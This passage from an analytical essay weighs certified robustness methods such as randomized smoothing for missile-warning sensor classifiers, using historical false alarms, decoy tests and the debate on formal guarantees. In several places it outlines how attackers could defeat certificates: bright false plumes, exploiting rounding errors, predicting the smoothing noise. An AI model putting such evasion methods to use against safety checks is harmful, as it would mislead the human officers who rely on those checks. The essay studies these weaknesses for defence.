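NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines worked, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages probably replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June and notes that some bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected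 chip fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was not certain.

Of the four alarms, this one involved the smallest change to the data by any of the usual measures. Turning 000 into 200 alters one digit, so its L0 size is 1. But if a classifier for these messages had an L0 certificate of radius 1 for "no attack" at 000, it would also have to output "no attack" at 200, even if the report of 200 missiles were genuine.

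A checksum, which works like a message authentication code but without a secret key, deals with this fault better. NORAD added such a check, along with software that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. According to GAO, it also stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages. A certified classifier of sensor data would not have helped, because the fault came after the analysis and would have sent out the false warning even if the classifier had correctly answered "no missile".

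### 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that it went on to report five launches and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

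He also doubted the alert because he did not expect a surprise attack and thought a real one would involve many more missiles. The system was new and known to be unreliable. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing, although radar could not yet have detected missiles that had only just left the United States. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure this was possible in the circumstances. He put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50 and felt certain it was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

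According to the BBC, Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors and may have saved the world. Podvig finds that the alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. He thinks that others would probably have recognised it as false anyway, and that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching anything. Podvig's version is more convincing because it considers the rest of the command chain, but there is little written evidence, and Petrov's judgement was correct in both versions.

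An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. According to RFE/RL, the satellite registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how American satellites avoid mistaking reflected sunlight for a missile. Their sensors use infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from low clouds passes through the absorbing air on the way down and again on the way up, so little of it reaches the satellite. High clouds have less absorbing air above them, so their reflections can remain brighter. The system also compares each bright spot with earlier and later readings, since missiles move and most natural sources do not.

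The 1983 alarm is the closest of the four to the situation a norm-bounded certificate describes, because the sunlight added a measurable amount of light to an otherwise quiet scene. Nobody has published that amount. A certificate for the quiet scene could have helped only if the reflection was weaker than the faintest launch the system had to detect. Filters like the American ones can remove much stronger reflections if they differ from a plume in wavelength or movement.

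The "highest" rating measured how well the signal met the program's criteria, but those criteria were wrong for that lighting. A large certified radius on a wrong answer has the same weakness.

### 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole on a path that peaked at about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

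Norway had notified Russia of a campaign of three rockets, with a launch possible on any day between 15 January and 10 February. Podvig thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than those previously launched from the site.

How long the alarm lasted is unknown. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005), Russia never officially disclosed the details, but the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. Russia Matters reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. That day, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. According to the Oslo Nuclear Project, which works from Norwegian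 archives, the claim shocked the Norwegian authorities.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects the president with the military leadership. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig doubts Yeltsin's story because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it, and because some evidence suggests that officers only demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch.

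The radar's data were accurate, so there was no perturbation for a certificate to cover. A classifier that labeled the echo "rocket" would have been right. To label it "threat" or "no threat" reliably, the classifier would have needed information that the echo did not contain, such as the Norwegian notice.

### Jamming, false positions and lasers

The best-known deliberate deceptions of warning radars targeted air defences. On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers attacked Hamburg and dropped bundles of aluminium strips that reflected radar waves. German radars received so many false echoes that operators could not direct the defences properly, and the British lost only 12 aircraft. Together the strips reflected far more energy than a single bomber, so a robustness certificate covering small changes to a bomber's echo would not have applied.

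Attackers now often target satellite navigation, either by drowning out the satellites' weak signals or by sending false ones that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. In June 2017 about 20 ships in the Black Sea reported that their receivers placed them at an airport. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because of GPS interference. These incidents show that interference also affects countries that are not openly at war with each other, but they don't show that anyone has deceived a missile warning sensor.

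There is less evidence on lasers. In 1997 the US military fired ground-based lasers at one of its own satellites, and even a low-power laser reportedly saturated the infrared sensor temporarily. In 2006 the head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, acknowledged that China had illuminated one of them with a laser, without harming its ability to collect information. Russian officials say their Peresvet laser can blind satellites in low orbits, but they have not publicly demonstrated this.

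Together these cases show that a ground laser can reach a satellite's sensor and that at least one country has illuminated another's satellite, but not that anyone has dazzled a warning satellite to hide a launch. They may not carry over to warning satellites at 36,000 kilometres, partly because the same beam is about 1,300 times weaker there than at 1,000 kilometres. The low-orbit warning satellites that the United States is planning will lose much of the protection that distance gives.

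It can also be hard to distinguish deliberate dazzling from natural or accidental light. In late 1975 intense infrared light from the Soviet Union affected American warning satellites, and the press suspected a laser. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. A patch certificate might cover a small area saturated by either source, but it could not identify which one was responsible.

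### Decoys in war and in flight tests

Decoys can be accidental. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's lengthened Scud missiles often broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and American Patriot batteries had to find the warhead among the pieces falling alongside it.

The United States has used decoys to test its defence against intercontinental missiles. In the first intercept test, in October 1999, a mock warhead flew with one large balloon. The interceptor hit the warhead, but Pentagon officials later acknowledged that the interceptor had drifted off course and had detected the balloon first. Critics argued that the balloon helped the interceptor find the target area because it was much brighter than the warhead. The defence also had advance information about what both objects would look like.

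Later tests were more demanding. In March 2019 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, fired two interceptors at one target. It said the first destroyed the warhead and the second, having detected no other warhead among the debris and remaining objects, hit the "most lethal object" left. The Pentagon's independent testing office has said the system can stop a small number of long-range missiles that use simple countermeasures, if all its sensors support it.

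The agency relies on these results when it argues that the system can protect the country from a limited attack. It expects to get better at telling warheads from decoys as it combines data from more sensors, including the new radar in Alaska. A decoy that looks like a warhead to one sensor may still differ in temperature, movement or radar reflection. Matching all three is difficult, particularly for a country that has carried out few flight tests.

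The American Physical Society was much more sceptical in its 2025 study. It considered only a small number of relatively unsophisticated missiles, such as North Korea might launch, and still found reliable defence a daunting challenge. It expected many of the hard problems to remain unsolved throughout the 15 years the study covered. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea could develop decoys and other simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

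Both sides can accept the test results but disagree about whether the decoys tested resemble those an adversary would use. Outsiders can't settle this because the details of the decoys are secret. The public evidence supports the agency's claim for simple decoys that differ measurably from the warhead, but it does not show that the defence could cope with unfamiliar decoys designed to remove those differences.

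A certified classifier would face the same problem. An adversary's decoy could resemble the warhead more closely than any test decoy, which would leave less room for certified radii. High certified accuracy on the test decoys would not reveal this.

### What is missing from the record

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from these cases. Podvig calls documentary evidence of Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. American records have gaps too. The public did not know about a third false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive obtained declassified documents. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by computer or communications faults, though its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times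 a year. In 1985 GAO reported that false events "have not stopped".

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are false alarms that people noticed and corrected. They make human judgement look more reliable than a complete record might. A deception that hid a test launch might never appear in any file. The lack of proven spoofing in peacetime is poor evidence about war, since an adversary with a working method has reason to save it.

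Even if a perfect investigation had found no deception in the 147 American cases of possible threats from 1979 and early 1980, the true rate of deception could still be as high as about 2 percent. That upper limit comes from the rule of three (3/147, at 95 percent confidence), which assumes the cases were independent. It would apply only to similar peacetime conditions.

Nobody has published a trial of a certified model on missile warning data. The thousands of routine detections behind the conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted would suit one, because they include natural sources that looked enough like missiles to need a human decision. A trial could measure how often a classifier labels these sources correctly, how large its certified radii are, and how often it certifies a wrong label. It would also need recordings of real launches, including faint ones, because a classifier that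 always output "no missile" would label every natural source correctly and could certify that label at any radius.

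## What a certificate would tell a warning officer

If a classifier did well in such a trial and a warning centre began showing its certificates to the people who judge each report, how much the certificates helped would depend on what those people have to decide. The fullest public account of their duties is still SI 534-16, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, though it may be dated.

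### Strategic and theater warning

The instruction sets different standards for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning informs the president and other national leaders and must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theater warning alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles, which leave them very little time to react. Theater commanders therefore accept more false reports in return for speed, a policy known as "assured" warning.

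Theater and strategic users rely on the same satellites and control station, so one classifier might serve both. For theater users, a designer could give most of the certified radius to launches and little to quiet scenes. Strategic users can't tolerate missed launches or false alarms, but the two radii together still can't exceed the distance between a quiet scene and a launch. Hayes doubts that unambiguous warning is a realistic standard, because real information is usually degraded. The instruction also treats some anomalous reports as unavoidable.

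The instruction also defines two errors, for the theater system only. A false report is one that operators release although the event didn't happen or didn't meet the release criteria. A mission failure is a missile event that met the criteria but that the operator didn't release. Either error could occur with a valid certificate. If a false heat source leads the classifier to output "missile", the report can be false even if the proof is correct. If an adversary launches a real rocket as a decoy, a report of it might not count as false under this definition, since the event did happen.

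A certificate for the label "missile" also covers only detection, which is one part of the officer's work. Discrimination depends on things like the missile's heading and location, and a small change to an image could shift the estimated heading without changing the label, so certifying the heading would take a separate proof. Notification comes after discrimination and needs its own checks, as the 1980 alarm showed.

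Even the word "certified" could cause confusion. Under the instruction, a Strategic Command office called J65 certifies satellite data for use in the warning systems. This is presumably an administrative approval of the data source, unrelated to perturbation sets. An officer who saw "certified" on a screen could easily think somebody had checked the event.

### The certificate in plain words

Suppose the classifier labels an image "missile" with a certified L2 radius of 0.3, and a typical plume has a norm of 1. In words an officer could read, the certificate means:

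> If nothing changed this image by more than 0.3, the classifier would have given the unchanged image the same answer.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard way to use a certificate. The defender runs the certification on the input that arrived, uses the answer if it is certified at the chosen radius, and otherwise abstains.

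The sentence has some value because it rules out weak deceptions. No false plume with a norm below 0.3 could have turned a scene that the classifier would call "no missile" into this image. A false plume with a norm of 1, as bright as a typical real one, remains possible.

The certificate doesn't show whether the answer is true, whether someone has already spoofed the input, or whether the attacker stayed within the limit of 0.3. An officer who wants to know if a missile is on its way needs to know all three.

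Wrong answers can be certified too. For a correctly labelled launch, the nearest different answer may come from an attacker's doctored image, but for an image that is already spoofed, it may be the correct answer. Cullen and colleagues explain that a large certified radius then means the image would have to change a lot before the classifier labelled it correctly.

Their simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a 75 percent share. The smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.67σ, including the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

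Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. In missile warning, even that is unreliable, because officers who treated every uncertified launch as suspect would most doubt the faintest real launches, which lie closest to the background.

### What a certificate does to the odds

A certificate can still be evidence, in the way that a medical test is. Its value depends on how often genuine launches and spoofed ones receive it:

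odds after = odds before × (share of genuine launches certified / share of spoofed launches certified)

Suppose that, before the certificate appears, other evidence puts the odds that a reported attack is genuine at 1 to 10,000.

| Genuine launches certified | Spoofed launches certified | Factor | Odds that the report is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 70% | 35% | 2 | 1 to 5,000 |
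| 70% | 7% | 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 1 to 13,600 |

If real and false reports are certified equally often, a certificate doesn't change the odds that a report is real. If 70 percent of real reports and 35 percent of false ones are certified, a certificate doubles the odds, but the report is still almost certainly false. A missing certificate would then lower the odds to about 1 to 22,000.

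The last row describes an attacker who makes false plumes brighter than most real ones. Brighter plumes tend to get larger radii, so the certificate would count slightly against the report. An officer who didn't know about this tactic would count it in the report's favor.

A second sensor can do far more. A radar might detect 90 percent of real launches and falsely report a launch 1 percent of the time when there is none. If the attacker can't deceive the radar, its confirmation multiplies the odds of a real launch by 90, from 1:10,000 to about 1:110.

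The share of spoofed launches that get certified is the hardest number to obtain. A test team could estimate it by staging deceptions and counting how many are certified. If 7 of 20 were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and the factor anywhere from 1.2 to 4.5. A real adversary would also choose a different method from the test team's. Cullen and colleagues note that doctored inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie near a boundary between classes, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, wrong answers received certificates comparable to those for ordinary pictures, which would put the factor close to 1.

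An officer might nevertheless treat the certificate as strong evidence. Falcone and colleagues write that a warning reaches the White House when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". If a display added "certified" to a weak report, that could be enough for someone to rate it as medium confidence. Falcone and colleagues also describe automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Attacks are so rare that a system can correctly report "no attack" day after day, and its operators come to think it is more accurate than it is. The effect is worse when they can't see the original data. In the fictional scene that opens the article, new software has cut the operator off from the raw sensor output.

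### False certificates from sampling

Randomized smoothing adds another source of error because it relies on sampling. At the α of 0.001 that Cohen and colleagues use, each certification has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an invalid certificate. That risk is small for one photograph, but a warning system that examined slightly more than one candidate event per second would process about 100,000 inputs a day and could produce up to 100 invalid certificates a day on average.

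The real number would probably be lower, because α is an upper limit. Many of the invalid certificates would also overstate the radius only slightly. But a designer doesn't have to rely on this, because a much stricter α has little downside. At about 365 million inputs per decade, limiting invalid certificates to one per decade requires an α of about 3 in a billion.

If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, reducing the error rate α from 0.001 to 3 in a billion reduces the certified radius by only a tenth, from 3.2σ to 2.9σ. If 1 percent of the copies get a different label, the same change reduces the radius from about 2.2σ to 2.1σ. The main burden is computation, since certifying 100,000 inputs a day with 10,000 copies each takes a billion runs of the network, or nearly 12,000 per second.

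The stricter α also requires noise that an attacker can't predict. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the defender draws fresh noise for every input and that the attacker doesn't know it in advance. An attacker who predicted the noise could look for a change that fools those particular noisy copies.

A certificate does not reduce the risk of spoofing. A decoy or a replayed recording can receive a certificate whose sampling error is below 3 in a billion. That figure is not the probability of a false alarm, but it would look like it on the officer's screen.

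Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a certificate that takes less computation but would suit missile warning badly. They replace the long calculation with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs, so that an attack within the radius can produce a wrongly approved answer for at most a share α of future inputs, on average. On ImageNet, with α at 5 percent and an L2 radius of 0.14, the test approved 56 percent of pictures, while full smoothing with 2,000 runs per picture certified 70 percent. The certification step took one run with the quick test and 1,950 with full smoothing.

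The guarantee is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state clearly that it doesn't apply to any particular input or class. This is a problem for a warning officer, who cares almost entirely about one rare class. Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 inputs, or 0.02 percent, show missile launches. The quick test could approve a wrong answer for every one of them and use only a tiny part of its 5 percent allowance.

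### A certificate that states its conditions

A more useful certificate would name everything it depends on. For a satellite image, it could read:

> The classifier labels this event "missile" and would give the same label to any image within 0.3 of the one it received, on a scale where a typical plume measures 1. The undisturbed scene would therefore have received the same label, provided that (1) the frames are current and came unaltered from the named satellite; (2) glare, lasers and false heat sources together changed the image by no more than 0.3; (3) the software and network weights are the approved versions; and (4) no attacker could predict the noise used in the certification. This does not show that a missile caused the light, or that the missile carries a warhead. Radar cannot check the event for about seven more minutes.

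The certificate includes its scale because a radius of 2 might cover all the other examples in one dataset and none in another, as Cullen and colleagues point out.

Different people would have to vouch for the conditions:

| Condition | Who could vouch for it | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Current, unaltered frames | Ground station operators and the custodians of the secret keys | Authentication codes, times and serial numbers |
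| A change of at most 0.3 | Sensor engineers for natural glare, intelligence analysts for an adversary's equipment | Saturated pixels, the sun's position, a second satellite's view |
| Approved software and weights | The board that approves changes to the system | Digital fingerprints of the files, allowance for rounding errors |
| Unpredictable noise | Developers and security testers | The source of random numbers |

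Strategic Command already has people who do similar work. Under the 2011 instruction, a functional manager's office strictly controls the warning system's design and procedures, partly through configuration control boards. Such a board could approve a network and its certifier together, so nobody could retrain one without checking the other.

The second condition is the weak one, because nobody can measure how much the image has changed without the undisturbed image. A check can sometimes show that the condition is false. For example, ten saturated pixels where the background should be dark are a change of about 3.2, far outside the limit. But no check of the image alone can show that the condition is true, because a false plume as bright as a real one leaves no such sign.

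According to Hayes, each part of the theater system rates its own sensors, processors and communications, and the worst of the three ratings counts. Under the same sensible rule, a certificate with three confirmed conditions and one unknown would appear on the screen as "unknown". That would probably be its usual status in a crisis with a capable adversary.

Engineers can automate some of the checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that formal proofs depend on assumptions that designers make in advance, and recommends software that checks during operation whether those assumptions hold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the monitor also trigger a fallback when conditions leave the certified range. For a vehicle, the fallback is a "minimum risk maneuver", such as pulling over.

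Missile warning has no safe default, as a car does when it can pull over, because withholding a report risks hiding an attack and releasing it risks a false alarm. The best fallback is a person with access to the raw data and to other sensors, which is a reason not to build the kind of system in the fictional scene.

That person has limited time to review refused inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* certifies that a detector will refuse a successful attack, rather than that the classifier's answer will stay the same. A small change can't carry an input far past the boundary between two classes, so the detector refuses inputs close to a boundary and passes them to a fallback such as human review. With one standard image network and an L2 limit of 0.1 on the change, it refused every attack in the test and 3.6 percent of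 clean pictures. At that rate, 100,000 clean inputs a day would produce 3,600 needless refusals, or one every 24 seconds. If each took two minutes to review, the work would occupy five people around the clock.

The proof also covers only some of the refusals when designers use an ordinary network, whose exact Lipschitz constant is impractical to calculate. In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector refused every attack within the limit, but only 62 to 82 percent of these refusals came with a proof. The paper makes no claim about attackers who exceed the limit.

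A change of policy could make an honest "unknown" less risky. Falcone and colleagues favour a posture called "decide under attack", in which the president can order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proves false. Officers could then report their doubts without fearing that this would use up the time left to decide. They acknowledge that the posture could fail if an adversary sent convincing false signals through several systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel the order.

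### Are formal guarantees worth having?

Cullen and colleagues warn that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. People who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which changes are not worth trying, so access to them should be restricted. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by saying that a false sense of security could divert attention from better measures. They are predicting how people will behave, and they call for research on it, but the concern seems realistic for a warning officer with two minutes to decide.

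*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that formal guarantees are needed because tests alone can't show that they do. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding a serious failure.

To show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that a missile warning classifier makes fewer than one error per decade at 100,000 inputs a day, a team would need about 1.1 billion tests in a row without an error. That is 30 years of inputs. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker would choose different ones.

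A formal claim is also easier to refute than one based on tests. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample within the certified radius disproves a certificate. Independent inspectors therefore know what to look for. A claim based on tests, such as "90 percent of attacks fail", allows for individual failures, so one more doesn't disprove it.

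Showing that a randomized smoothing certificate is wrong takes statistical evidence, because the smoothed classifier's answer has to be estimated from samples. Jin and colleagues, in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), reported attacks that use a computer's rounding errors to violate certificates, including those from smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) reports failing to reproduce the smoothing result. It argues that the attack took the most common label in a sample as the smoothed classifier's true answer without checking that the sample was large enough to support that conclusion. It still treats rounding as a real gap in the proof and proposes a way to close it.

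Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a robustness certificate. Their approach needs a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, they note, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. A robustness certificate is such a proof, relating an image to a label, but the officer needs to know how the label relates to a missile.

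Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of a Mars lander. Engineers had proved that its onboard software would run correctly, but not that the craft would land safely. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

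*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an incomplete model can still be sound. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is useful if that is always true, even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Cryptographic checks can link a proof to a particular machine if the hardware is trustworthy, and monitors can detect when reality departs from the model. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down.

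Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest how to discount a guarantee for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a three-minute burn with one reading per second and ε = 0.001, this is 0.999^180, or about 84 percent. Years of recordings could provide a value of ε for solar glare but not for an adversary, because ε could be close to zero for decades and close to one on the day of an attack.

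If an adversary can produce a false plume as bright as a real one, a sound model of spoofing has to include it, and the separation limit then means that no quiet scene can be certified. If the designer leaves the false plume out, the proof may succeed, but it won't cover the most important attack.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, recommends it more for subjects that scientists understand well than for problems that depend on what individual people do. The optics of a telescope, the noise in a detector and the timing of a data link are well understood, but an adversary's choice of deception depends on individual people. One critic who commented on the paper went further and called the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". That is too sweeping for the sensor itself, where engineers can measure how far a laser spot spreads or how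 much an electronic gain drifts, but it is a fair description of any attempt to bound what an unknown enemy will do.

Neither side has much experience to cite. In 2022 Jin and colleagues knew of no certified classifier in use, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues said the technology was still at an early stage of readiness.

The two sides partly have different readers in mind. A certificate is a good tool for an engineer choosing between two networks, who has weeks to examine the assumptions and can reject a network whose output changes when each pixel shifts by one brightness level. An officer with a live report can't examine the assumptions. A certified radius helps that officer less than an alert that an assumption has failed, triggered, for example, by a saturated patch of pixels or a missing authentication code.
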